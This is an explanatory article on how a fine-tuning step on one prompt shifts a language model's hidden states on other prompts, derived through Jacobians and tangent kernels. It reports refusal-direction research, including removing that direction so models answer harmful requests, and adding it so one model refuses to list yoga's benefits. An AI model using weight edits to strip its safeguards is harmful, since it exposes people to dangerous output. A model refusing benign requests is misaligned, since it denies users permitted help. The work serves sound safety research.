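# How a gradient update on one input changes a model's hidden states on other inputs: Jacobians, tangent kernels and fine-tuning

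## The question and the background it needs

A neural network applies the same stored numbers, its weights, to every input, so a training step that adjusts the weights to fit one prompt also shifts the intermediate vectors the network computes for prompts it never trained on. How far do those vectors move, and in which direction? Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the input used for the training step the "updating example" and the input where the effect is measured the "observing example". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) labels the two inputs x and x′ and asks how training on x changes the prediction on x′. For a small enough step, the answer comes from a product of two matrices of derivatives, one for each input.

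The question matters for safety because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and later training on harmless material can weaken those refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, made two models substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more.

### Parameters, tokens and hidden states

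A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Most are entries of weight matrices, but it is convenient to list all N of them in one vector, θ, when taking derivatives. The model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. Each token starts out as an embedding, a vector of d numbers from a lookup table. Every layer then adds two contributions to that vector. An attention module adds information from the tokens at the current and earlier positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds a function of the current position alone. If h(t) is the vector for token t as it enters a layer, the layer computes

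u(t) = h(t) + Attn(h(1), …, h(t))

h_next(t) = u(t) + MLP(u(t))

with some normalisation steps left out. Because each module only ever adds, the vector at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the modules below, a decomposition that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, writes out in full. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses "residual stream" and "hidden state" for the same object, and "hidden state" is the term here: the vector of d activations that a model computes for one token at one layer, written h. Above the last layer, one more matrix turns the final hidden state into logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which makes them probabilities.

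A model uses the same weights at every position and for every prompt, which is why a training step on one input can change its hidden states on others. The direction of computation limits this effect. A hidden state at layer 20 depends only on the parameters of layer 20 and below, so a change in layer 25 cannot move it. It also depends only on its own token and earlier ones. The hidden states just before a chat model starts its reply are therefore a natural place to look for the difference between answering and refusing, because they can depend on the user's whole request. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) focus on these positions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

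### Loss, gradient and fine-tuning

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. For language models this is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the model's N parameters. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed.

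Gradient descent moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over the entire dataset at every step would be too slow, so training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step uses a few examples or even one. The single-example case is the simplest one for studying how an update on x changes the model's hidden states on x′.

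Differentiating the loss with respect to a hidden state h, instead of the parameters, gives the activation gradient g, a vector with d entries. It describes how the loss would respond if we changed h directly. But a training step changes hidden states only by changing parameters, as *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) points out, so h need not move in the direction of −g, even on the input used to compute the update.

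Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through a long first round. Scardapane (2024), in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland*, a textbook on neural networks, describes it as gradient descent on a small dataset of examples, which proceeds much like training from scratch. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Parameter-efficient methods update a small subset, or a small number of added parameters, and the most common of these is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W and adds a trainable correction, so that the layer computes with

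W + s·BA

where s is a fixed scale, B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. The shared inner dimension r of the two is the rank. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 64 adjusts 524,288, or about 3 per cent. Grant and colleagues used that rank on all the linear modules of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with about seven billion parameters. LoRA shrinks the set of weight changes that training can make. It does not confine the effect to the training prompts, because the correction BA takes part in the computation on every prompt. When LoRA is in use, θ in the formulas stands for the entries of the A and B matrices and N for their number.

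Most fine-tuning runs use Adam or one of its variants instead of plain SGD. These optimisers keep some of the previous step's direction and rescale the step for each parameter separately, so the update doesn't point exactly against the current gradient. Ren derives one-step formulas for plain gradient descent, as do Grant and colleagues, who also fine-tuned with AdamW, an Adam variant. Applying these formulas to runs that use Adam or its variants requires an extra assumption.

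### Refusals and trait directions

After its first round of training, a model predicts text and can imitate many kinds of speaker. Developers then apply post-training, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as a set of processes that may include fine-tuning on curated conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The part called refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests while still obeying ordinary ones.

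The standard measure of how well this holds up is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers instead of refusing. The name comes from work on jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get round refusals, but the measure also applies when a model has only been fine-tuned further. Arditi and colleagues used two scores to decide what counts as an answer. The first searches the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches memorised refusals but doesn't show whether a reply without those phrases is harmful or even coherent, so they also used a second model to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

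The figures depend on the set-up. Arditi and colleagues tested models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Without a jailbreak, the attack success rate was zero for the chat version of Llama-2 7B and 7 per cent for Qwen 7B. After an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal, Llama-2 7B answered 22.6 per cent of the requests with its default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message) and 79.9 per cent without it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. A comparison before and after fine-tuning is therefore informative only if the prompts, the grader and the system prompt stay the same.

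Attack success rate measures behaviour. To connect behaviour with hidden states, researchers look for a trait direction, which is a direction in the d-dimensional space of hidden states associated with a behaviour such as refusing or expressing malice. They usually find it by subtracting one average hidden state from another. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged each group's hidden states at a given layer and token position, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this across layers and positions, then used separate validation prompts to pick the difference vector that best controlled refusal with the least other disturbance.

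Arditi and colleagues showed that this direction has a causal effect on refusal. Models answered harmful requests when the component along it was removed from every hidden state, and refused harmless requests when the vector was added. One refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The results held in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Grant and colleagues built an "evil" direction in a similar way from malicious and non-malicious replies, averaging over the tokens of each reply. A direction for a character trait like this one is also called a persona vector. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is also a difference of averages, taken between a model's default hidden states and those it produces while playing other characters.

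Given a trait direction, we can measure how far h moves along it. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, with an average of (3, 1) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length one. If fine-tuning moves the hidden state on some harmful prompt by (−0.5, 2), the projection onto the refusal direction falls by 0.5. The much larger movement in the second coordinate does not affect the projection. A small shift in hidden states may therefore change refusals even when a much larger one would not.

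*Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that a direction which steers refusal need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) extracts separate directions from different sets of prompts and compares their effects. A fall in the projection onto one direction is therefore evidence that refusals may weaken, but one still has to count the refusals to find out whether they do.

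### First-order change and the two Jacobians

We can predict how a hidden state responds to a small weight change by approximating a curve with its tangent line over a short distance. For example, the function f = w² has derivative 2w, which is 6 at w = 3. If w increases by 0.1, the tangent line rises by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, while f itself rises by 3.1² − 3² = 0.61.

The error of 0.01 is the square of the change in w. A change ten times smaller gives a predicted rise of 0.06 and a true rise of 0.0601, so the prediction shrinks tenfold and the error shrinks a hundredfold. A change of 1 gives a predicted rise of 6 and a true rise of 7, which is a poor match. The prediction is a first-order approximation, which keeps the term proportional to the change and drops the terms in its square and higher powers. For a network, Ren shows that the dropped terms are typically of order η² after a single SGD step,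 provided the network is differentiable near the current parameters and its gradients stay bounded. He argues that the first-order term dominates over one step or a few, but grants that the dropped terms can matter over a long run. How small a step has to be also depends on how sharply the function curves. For f = 100w², the same change of 0.1 leaves an error of 1 instead of 0.01.

A network has many parameters, and a hidden state has many coordinates. The object that takes the place of the single derivative is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. For input x,

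J(x) = ∂h(x)/∂θ

has d rows, one for each coordinate of the hidden state, and N columns, one for each parameter. The first-order approximation for a change Δθ in the parameters then reads

h(x; θ + Δθ) ≈ h(x; θ) + J(x)Δθ

With d = 4,000 and seven billion parameters, J(x) has 28 trillion entries for one token at one layer, so in practice software computes products with it without ever writing out the full matrix. Many of its columns are zero because they correspond to parameters above that layer. To check the approximation, one can run the same text through the model before and after the update and subtract the first hidden state from the second, which is how Grant and colleagues obtain the true change.

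The Jacobian depends on the input, so the same weight change can affect the output differently on different inputs. In the model f(x) = w·x, where w is a single weight and x a single number, the derivative of the output with respect to w is x. Raising w by 0.1 therefore raises the output by 0.2 on x = 2 and by 0.5 on x = 5, and lowers it by 0.1 on x = −1. When the weight change comes from a training step on one input, the effect on another input depends on the Jacobians of both. For a network's outputs, Ren identifies the product of these two Jacobians with the empirical neural tangent kernel, a central object in the theory of very wide networks.

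The machine learning literature also uses "Jacobian" for the derivatives of a network's output with respect to its input, with the weights held fixed. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) uses this matrix in the approximation f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + J_f(x)u, where u is a small change to the input. In the toy model f = w·x with w = 3, the derivative with respect to the input is 3 for every x, while the derivative with respect to the weight is x. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a related matrix in language models, the derivatives of the output probabilities with respect to a hidden state, to measure how much disturbing that state would change the prediction. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the two Jacobians for models of human vision. The Jacobian with respect to the stimulus describes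 the visual system's sensitivity to changes in an image, and the Jacobian with respect to the parameters shows which parts of the model most affect its response. An input Jacobian can predict the effect of rewording a prompt, but predicting the effect of fine-tuning on an unchanged prompt requires the Jacobian with respect to the parameters. From here on, J(x) means the parameter Jacobian.

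## The change in a hidden state after one gradient step

The approximation Δh(x′) ≈ J(x′)Δθ holds for any small change in the weights. When the change comes from a training step on x, Δθ contains the Jacobian for x. Substituting this Δθ into the approximation gives a formula for how a step on x changes the hidden state on x′.

### Deriving the formula

We first assume that the loss on x depends on the parameters only through one hidden state, h(x). This is false for a transformer, but it keeps the algebra short, and the correction is a sum of similar terms.

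If parameter θ_k rises slightly, coordinate i of the hidden state changes at the rate ∂h_i(x)/∂θ_k. Each unit of change in that coordinate changes the loss by g_i(x), the matching entry of the activation gradient. Adding up over all d coordinates gives

∂L/∂θ_k = Σ_i g_i(x) ∂h_i(x)/∂θ_k

The sum is entry k of the vector J(x)ᵀg(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. Gradient descent subtracts η times this vector from the parameters:

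Δθ = −η J(x)ᵀ g(x)

Inserting this Δθ into the first-order approximation for the other input gives

Δh(x′) ≈ J(x′)Δθ = −η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g(x)

From right to left, J(x)ᵀ converts the d numbers in g(x) into N parameter changes, and J(x′) converts those into d changes in the hidden state on x′. The step used no loss or correct answer for x′, so the formula contains neither and applies equally to a harmful prompt that is not in the training data.

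The product J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is the interaction matrix. It has d rows and d columns, so for d = 4,000 it holds 16 million entries, far fewer than either Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is

Σ_k ∂h_i(x′)/∂θ_k · ∂h_j(x)/∂θ_k

This entry is large in magnitude when the parameters that strongly affect coordinate j on x also strongly affect coordinate i on x′, with signs that mostly agree or mostly disagree. It is zero if the two coordinates share no parameters or if the contributions cancel. Because the entries can differ, the matrix can change the activation gradient's direction as well as its length. In his work on language-model outputs, Ren mostly tracked only the overall size of the corresponding matrix, and he names this as a limitation because that matrix can also change the direction of the update.

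Grant and colleagues derive the formula for hidden states within a single training sequence and call the products "Jacobian interaction matrices". The last line of the algebra doesn't require x′ to equal x, so the same derivation covers two different inputs. Two earlier works already contain this two-input version. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives it for the values at any layer of a network and for any input, whether or not it is in the training set. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) derives it line by line for a pretrained network with new final layers on top.

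Ren, Bae and colleagues also factor the activation gradient for a classifier trained with cross-entropy, writing −g(x) as the product of a "direction" and an "energy". The direction is the transposed Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state. The energy is the one-hot vector for the correct label minus the predicted probabilities. If the network already gives the correct label a probability near 1, the energy is close to zero, and a step on that example barely changes the hidden states on any input.

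They varied the energy by training the new final layers alone for different lengths of time before unfreezing the rest. The longer they did this, the closer the predictions were to the labels when full fine-tuning began, and the less the hidden states moved during it. They proved this trend for a two-layer linear model and saw it in several real networks. Their general bound on the movement is looser, as they acknowledge, and it assumes that the interaction matrices barely change during fine-tuning.

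### An exact example

The smallest useful case is a single layer, h = Wx, with a 2 by 2 weight matrix W. Let the training input be x = (1, 0), the other input x′ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation gradient g = (1, −2) and the learning rate η = 0.1.

With the four weights listed as W₁₁, W₁₂, W₂₁, W₂₂, the Jacobian for x has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The Jacobian for x′ has rows (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the second Jacobian by the transpose of the first gives the interaction matrix:

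J(x′)J(x)ᵀ = [0.6, 0; 0, 0.6]

This matrix is 0.6 times the identity, so it shrinks the gradient without changing its direction. The formula gives a change in h(x′) of −0.1 × 0.6 × (1, −2) = (−0.06, 0.12). For x, the matrix is the identity, and h(x) changes by (−0.1, 0.2).

Calculating the change directly from the weights gives the same result. The step lowers W₁₁ by 0.1, raises W₂₁ by 0.2 and leaves the second column of W unchanged, because the second entry of x is zero. Applying these weight changes to x′ gives 0.6 × (−0.1, 0.2) = (−0.06, 0.12). The 0.8 in x′ has no effect because it multiplies only unchanged weights. The two answers agree exactly because h is linear in W.

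For any pair of inputs to this layer, the interaction matrix is the dot product x·x′ times the identity, so, as Ren and colleagues note, it stays the same throughout training. The hidden state on an input at right angles to x, such as (0, 1), would not move. The hidden state on (−0.6, 0.8) would move by (0.06, −0.12), in the opposite direction to the hidden state on x.

### All the token positions of the training sequence

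In a transformer, a training sequence has a hidden state at every position of layer ℓ. The loss depends on all of them, both because it usually sums the prediction errors at many positions and because attention in the layers above ℓ carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Changing the hidden state at token 3 can therefore alter the prediction at token 50.

The layers above ℓ do, however, receive the input text only through the layer-ℓ hidden states. Grant and colleagues use this fact to repair the derivation. Write h_t(x) for the hidden state at position t, J_t(x) for its Jacobian, and g_t(x) for the derivative of the total loss with respect to h_t(x), with the other hidden states of the same layer held fixed. The step changes the parameters at or below layer ℓ by a sum over positions,

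Δθ = −η Σ_t J_t(x)ᵀ g_t(x)

and so the hidden state at position s of the other input changes by

Δh_s(x′) ≈ −η Σ_t J_s(x′) J_t(x)ᵀ g_t(x)

Each position in the training sequence contributes a term to the sum, with its own interaction matrix. If the step uses a batch, the sum includes the tokens of every example in it.

When x′ is the training sequence itself, one term comes from the position being measured and the rest (499 in a 500-token text) come from other positions, including later ones. The hidden state at token 3 does not depend on token 50, but an error at token 50 changes the shared weights, which changes the hidden state at token 3 the next time the model processes the text.

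The other positions can outweigh a token's own gradient. Extend the single-layer example to a training sequence of two tokens. The first is as before, with input (1, 0) and gradient (1, −2). The second has input (0.8, 0.6) and gradient (−3, 0). The dot product of the two inputs is 0.8, so the first token's hidden state changes by

−0.1 × [(1, −2) + 0.8 × (−3, 0)] = (0.14, 0.2)

On its own gradient alone it would have changed by (−0.1, 0.2). The second token has reversed the sign of the first coordinate.

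### Why the weights above the layer drop out

For a layer-20 hidden state in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the columns of J_s(x′) for the weights in layers 21 to 28 are zero. A training step also changes those weights, but multiplying by J_s(x′) removes their contribution to the change in the hidden state. If a fine-tuning run freezes the embeddings and layers 1 to 20 and trains only what is above them, the hidden states up to layer 20 stay the same on every input, however long the run lasts.

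The upper weights still affect the update to the lower ones. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss down through layers 21 to 28, so g_t(x) depends on the weights in those layers before the step. Two models with identical lower halves and different upper halves would have the same interaction matrices at layer 20, but the same training example could move their layer-20 hidden states in different directions.

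Some models use the same matrix for the token embeddings and the logits. The loss then depends on that matrix directly as well as through the layer-ℓ hidden states, so the formula needs an extra term for the direct dependence.

### The error term

The exact change in a hidden state is the change given by the formula plus a remainder. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Score-based Generative Models* (2026) calls the corresponding term for network outputs a "nonlinear remainder". The remainder was zero in the single-layer example, but two layers are enough to produce one, even without a nonlinear function between them.

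A scalar example is h = w₂w₁x, with w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, x = 1, g = 1 and learning rate η = 0.1. The derivative of h is 1 with respect to w₁ and 2 with respect to w₂. One gradient step therefore lowers w₁ to 1.9 and w₂ to 0.8, and h falls from 2 to 1.52, a change of −0.48. The interaction matrix is the single number 1² + 2² = 5, so the formula predicts a change of −0.1 × 5 = −0.5. The error of 0.02 is the product of the two weight changes, 0.1 × 0.2. For another input, x′ = 0.5, the predicted change is −0.25 and the true change is −0.24. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error on x falls to 0.0002.

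The error arises because the upper weight and the value it multiplies both change in the same step. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows the same mechanism in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear functions. After one step, each layer's updated weights act on a hidden state from the layer below, which has also changed. In a transformer, the MLPs and the softmax inside attention also add curvature.

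*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* gives a general formula for the leading part of the error. It is η²/2 times a sum in which each term multiplies a second derivative of the hidden state on x′, two first derivatives on training inputs, and two activation gradients. Doubling all the activation gradients therefore doubles the predicted change but quadruples this part of the error. The second derivatives depend on x′, so a step small enough for an accurate prediction on one prompt may be too large on another.

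The same second derivatives determine how the interaction matrix changes during the step. In the two-weight example, it drops from 5 to 1.9² + 0.8² = 4.25. A second step therefore requires recomputing the Jacobians. Reusing the original ones over many steps adds a further error that a one-step test cannot detect.

The optimiser is a separate source of error. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* allows each parameter its own learning rate, which amounts to placing a matrix Λ of relative rates between the Jacobians:

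Δh(x′) ≈ −η J(x′) Λ J(x)ᵀ g(x)

This accounts for Adam's rescaling of each parameter's update but not its momentum from earlier steps, so predicting an Adam step accurately also requires the optimiser's stored averages.

### Comparing the activation gradient with the real change

A single backward pass computes the activation gradient at every layer and position, so it is much easier to obtain than the change in hidden states. If −g_t(x) pointed in nearly the same direction as Δh_t(x), researchers could tell which way training would move the hidden state without taking a step. In the simplified case with one hidden state, that would require J(x)J(x)ᵀ to be close to a multiple of the identity. With many positions, the contributions from other tokens would also have to be small or point in the same direction.

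Grant and colleagues tested how close the two directions are in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 100 sequences from a dataset of malicious replies. For each sequence, they started from the original model, updated all the parameters with one SGD step at a learning rate of 0.0001, and measured the change in the hidden states on that sequence at each token and layer. They then computed the cosine between this change and −g_t, averaged over tokens.

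The cosine between the two vectors was positive. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activation gradient and the change in the hidden state are not equivalent in practice, but that the gradient still provides meaningful information about the change.

However, a positive result was close to guaranteed because they measured the change on the sequence they had trained on. The dot products of −g_t(x) and the predicted Δh_t(x), summed over positions, equal η times the squared length of the loss gradient for the parameters up to layer ℓ, so the sum cannot be negative. This strongly favours a positive average cosine but does not guarantee one, because long gradients count for more in the sum than in the average. The sum is not constrained in this way when x′ differs from x, as with the input (−0.6, 0.8) in the single-layer example. The measurement is therefore good evidence that the gradient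 and the change differ, but weak evidence about how training on one prompt affects another.

Grant and colleagues also did not test the formula itself. They compared the real change with −g_t, without computing the sum over interaction matrices. The gap they found could come from the matrices changing the gradient's direction, from the other tokens or from the error term, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish these causes.

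For safety, movement along a trait direction usually matters more, and a positive cosine does not guarantee that the gradient predicts even the sign of that movement. In the two-token example, the first token's −g is (−1, 2) and its real change is (0.14, 0.2), so their cosine is about 0.48. If the trait direction were the first coordinate, the gradient would predict a decrease in the trait, but the real change would be an increase.

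At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cosine between −g_t and the "evil" direction averaged only 0.0122 over 200 malicious sequences. Nearly all of the gradient lies outside that direction, so an interaction matrix that mixed even a little of the rest into it could cancel or reverse the trait component. In the one-step test, the cosine between the actual change and the "evil" direction became positive only at the later layers.

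Comparisons between two training set-ups look more dependable. Grant and colleagues repeated the single step with the "evil" vector added to the model's hidden states while they computed the gradient, which turns −g_t away from that direction. When they then removed the vector, the measured change in hidden states pointed less towards "evil" than after an ordinary step in 88 per cent of sequences at layer 16 and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. Putting a malicious instruction in the prompt instead, which shifts the gradient less, had the same effect in 67, 93 and 93 per cent of sequences at those layers. In separate training runs, forcing the sign of the gradient's component along the "evil" direction also changed how malicious the model became.

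### What follows for studies that read the gradient

*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses activation gradients to choose training data for language models. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each candidate example, a small language model generates answers, and the method projects the gradients at the answers' tokens onto the dictionary directions, with the stated aim "to characterize how each sample would update the model". By the formula above, these projections describe which changes in the hidden states would lower the loss. The update also depends on the interaction matrices, which the projections leave out, so a large projection onto a direction does not establish that training will move hidden states along it. The projections may still be useful for ranking examples.

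*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) follows the real update more closely. It splits the loss gradient into three parts, estimates how far each one pushes the parameters towards representing a given feature in the residual stream, and adjusts the estimates for Adam's update steps.

A more basic limitation for studying spillover is that the activation gradient g(x) does not depend on x′. It is the same vector whether x′ is a request for a recipe or for a weapon, so identifying which prompts a training step will affect requires J(x′).

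Including J(x′) costs less than the size of the Jacobians suggests. For a trait direction v, taking the dot product of v with both sides of the token-level formula gives

v·Δh_s(x′) ≈ −η ∇_θ[v·h_s(x′)] · ∇_θL(x)

The first gradient on the right-hand side is the gradient of the trait projection on the other prompt, and the second is the loss gradient on the training input. Each takes one backward pass to compute, and their dot product predicts the movement along v without storing an interaction matrix in memory. In the single-layer example with v = (1, 0), the two gradients are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (1, 0, −2, 0). Their dot product is 0.6, which gives the same change of −0.06 as before. A researcher with only a few prompts to check can instead take the step and measure the change directly, and this measurement includes the error term.

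## What makes the Jacobians of two inputs align

In the single-layer example, the interaction matrix was the number x·x′ times the identity, so one dot product determined how a step on x would affect h(x′). In most networks, the interaction matrix J(x′)J(x)ᵀ acts differently on different directions of the activation gradient.

### Why one number is not enough

To first order, the change in h(x′) is the interaction matrix times the push, −ηg(x). If the push is (1, 0), the identity matrix leaves it unchanged, 0.1 times the identity shrinks it to (0.1, 0), and minus the identity reverses it. The matrix [0, −1; 1, 0] rotates it to (0, 1), so h(x′) moves only in the coordinate where the push was zero. The matrix [1, 0; 0, −1] keeps the first coordinate of any push and reverses the second. The push depends on the training loss, so with this matrix an update on either input can move the other's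 hidden state in the direction of the push under one loss and in the opposite direction under another.

*MLPs at the EOC* (2025) accordingly defines the tangent kernel of a network with several outputs as a matrix for each pair of inputs. Researchers often reduce this matrix to a single number for convenience. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the dot product of the two Jacobians written out as lists of numbers. Dividing it by d gives the average movement along the push, over random pushes of length one. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and dividing it by √d gives the typical (root-mean-square) length of the response to such a push. The rotation above has trace 0 and norm 1.41. The identity and its negative have the same norm, but their traces are 2 and −2. So the trace does not detect the rotation, and the norm does not distinguish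 the identity, which leaves a push unchanged, from its negative, which reverses it.

The cosine divides the trace by the product of the two Jacobians' Frobenius norms, which puts it between −1 and 1. This makes pairs of inputs comparable, but it discards how sensitive the hidden state on x′ is to the parameters. If J(x′) has a very large norm, the hidden state on x′ can move more with a cosine of 0.1 than the hidden state on a less sensitive input would with a cosine of 0.9.

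All of these numbers average over directions. A training step has one specific g, and a question about refusals concerns one trait direction v, so the relevant number is vᵀJ(x′)J(x)ᵀg, which can be large even when the trace of J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is zero. Tangent-space overlap, a measure for whole sets of inputs, uses the worst direction instead of the average.

### A two-layer network

The smallest network that shows all of these effects is

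h = A·ReLU(Bx)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Write u for ReLU(Bx), the activations of the middle units, and D for the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on (has a positive input) and a 0 for each unit that is off. Training updates both A and B.

The loss gradient for A is g uᵀ. Subtracting η times this from A and applying the result to u′ changes h(x′) by −η(u′·u)g. For B, the gradient first has to come down through A and the active units, which gives D Aᵀg xᵀ. The resulting change in B acts on x′ and then passes up through the units that are on for x′, so it changes h(x′) by −η(x′·x)A D′D Aᵀg. Adding the two contributions gives

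J(x′)J(x)ᵀ = (u′·u) I + (x′·x) A D′D Aᵀ

The first term measures how similar the activations are. It never rotates a push, and it cannot reverse one because ReLU outputs are never negative. The second term measures how similar the inputs are, filtered by the units that are on for both, and it can reverse or rotate a push.

Let A = [1, −1; 1, 1], B = I and x = (1, 2). Both units are on for x, and u = (1, 2). The table gives the interaction matrix between x and x′ for five choices of x′.

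| x′ | Interaction matrix | Trace | Frobenius norm | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | [15, 0; 0, 15] | 30 | 21.2 | 1 |
| (2, −1) | [2, 0; 0, 2] | 4 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| (3, −1) | [4, 1; 1, 4] | 8 | 5.8 | 0.24 |
| (1, −3) | [−4, −5; −5, −4] | −8 | 9.1 | −0.31 |
| (−1, −1) | [0, 0; 0, 0] | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The input (2, −1) is orthogonal to x, so in the single-layer example its hidden state would not change. Here it does change, because the first unit is on for both inputs. For (−1, −1), both units are off, so a small step on x doesn't change its hidden state, even though x′·x is −3.

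For (3, −1), a push on one coordinate also moves the other. With g = (1, 0) and η = 0.01, the formula predicts a change of (−0.04, −0.01). Recomputing h(x′) after the step gives an actual change of (−0.0399, −0.01).

The input (1, −3) is the hardest to summarize with a single number. A push along (1, 1) comes out reversed and nine times as long, while a push along (1, −1) comes out unchanged. From the trace of −8 or the cosine of −0.31 alone, a reader might conclude that every push is reversed.

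### Local elasticity

If input similarity counts only through shared active units, a training step should have a more local effect in a ReLU network than in a linear one. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, proposed this as a general property of nonlinear networks. They called a classifier locally elastic if a step on x changes its prediction on x′ a lot when the inputs are similar and little when they are not. They measured this by dividing the absolute change in the prediction on x′ by the absolute change on x. For a single output and a small step, this ratio is |J(x′)J(x)ᵀ| over J(x)J(x)ᵀ, because the learning rate and the size of the error cancel.

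Their first datasets were artificial. One had two closed curves twisted around each other, one per class, and the other had two nested diamond-shaped walls. They correlated the ratio for pairs of points with the distance between the points along the curve or wall. The correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 in ReLU networks, and −0.48 and −0.14 in linear networks of the same size. The average ratio on the curves was 0.44 for the ReLU network and 0.68 for the linear one. A network with sigmoid units, which switch on gradually, had a correlation of −0.99, so the effect does not need ReLU's sharp cut-off.

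The two-layer formula explains the gap. He and Su worked out the case where only the first layer trains and the output is a single number. In that case, the linear network's ratio, before taking absolute values, is the input similarity. The ReLU network's ratio is that similarity multiplied by the fraction of the units active on x that are also active on x′. For inputs of length one and many random units without biases, that fraction is 1 minus the angle between the inputs divided by 180°. This agrees with the expected kernel in *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton--Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026). At 60° the linear ratio is 0.5 and the ReLU ratio is 0.33. At 180° the linear network's prediction on x′ moves as far as its prediction on x, in the opposite direction, while the ReLU network's prediction on x′ does not move.

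There is less evidence from real images. In a single example with three pictures, He and Su updated ResNet-152, a large image classifier, on a photograph of a tabby cat. Its predictions changed more on a tiger cat than on a warplane, although the warplane was closer to the tabby in raw pixels. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, was 0.03 for the tiger cat and 0.002 for the warplane.

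They also tried to sort images into two unlabelled classes by how strongly a step on each image affected the others. On handwritten 5s and 9s, this was 89.3 per cent accurate, against 56.3 per cent for K-means, a standard clustering method. On 3s and 5s, the same version was 50.3 per cent accurate, which is chance level, against 69.0 per cent for K-means. When the network had random initial weights instead of trained ones, accuracy on 5s and 9s was only 59.0 per cent, which suggests that training had made the Jacobians of images of the same digit more aligned.

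In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) found that straightforward extensions of the ratio to classifiers with many outputs detected locality poorly. They replaced the changes in output with KL divergences and averaged over pairs of images. On three image datasets, the new measure was clearly higher within a class than between classes, and its within-class value stayed fairly steady during training. In regression networks, the original ratio started low, rose quickly and then stayed high, so late in training an update on one point changed predictions across much of the input space. How local a network's updates are therefore depends on the task and the stage of training as well as the architecture.

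### Deeper networks and transformers

Both terms in the two-layer formula follow one pattern, and it carries over to any depth. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies a vector z on input x to produce y = Wz, and let C be the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to y. The gradient step changes W by −ηCᵀg zᵀ. Applying this change to z′ and following it up to h(x′) shows that W contributes

(z′·z) C′Cᵀ

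to the interaction matrix. The first factor compares the vectors going into W, and the second compares how W's output affects the hidden state on the two inputs. In the two-layer network, A has z = u and C = I, while B has z = x and C = AD. Summing over all the weight matrices gives the whole interaction matrix, plus a bare C′Cᵀ for each bias vector, since a bias acts in the same way on every input.

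Yang (2020) derived this in *Tensor Programs II* for networks with one output, where C′Cᵀ is the dot product of two backpropagated gradients. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the same split as a forward kernel multiplied, entry by entry, by a backward kernel. Because the factors multiply, a matrix contributes nothing if either factor is zero.

For a transformer, which reuses each weight matrix at every token position, Yang's general formula sums over every pair of uses, one from each input:

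Σ_W Σ_p Σ_q (z′_p·z_q) C′_p C_qᵀ

Here p runs over positions in x′ and q over positions in x. Different kinds of matrix make quite different contributions to this sum:

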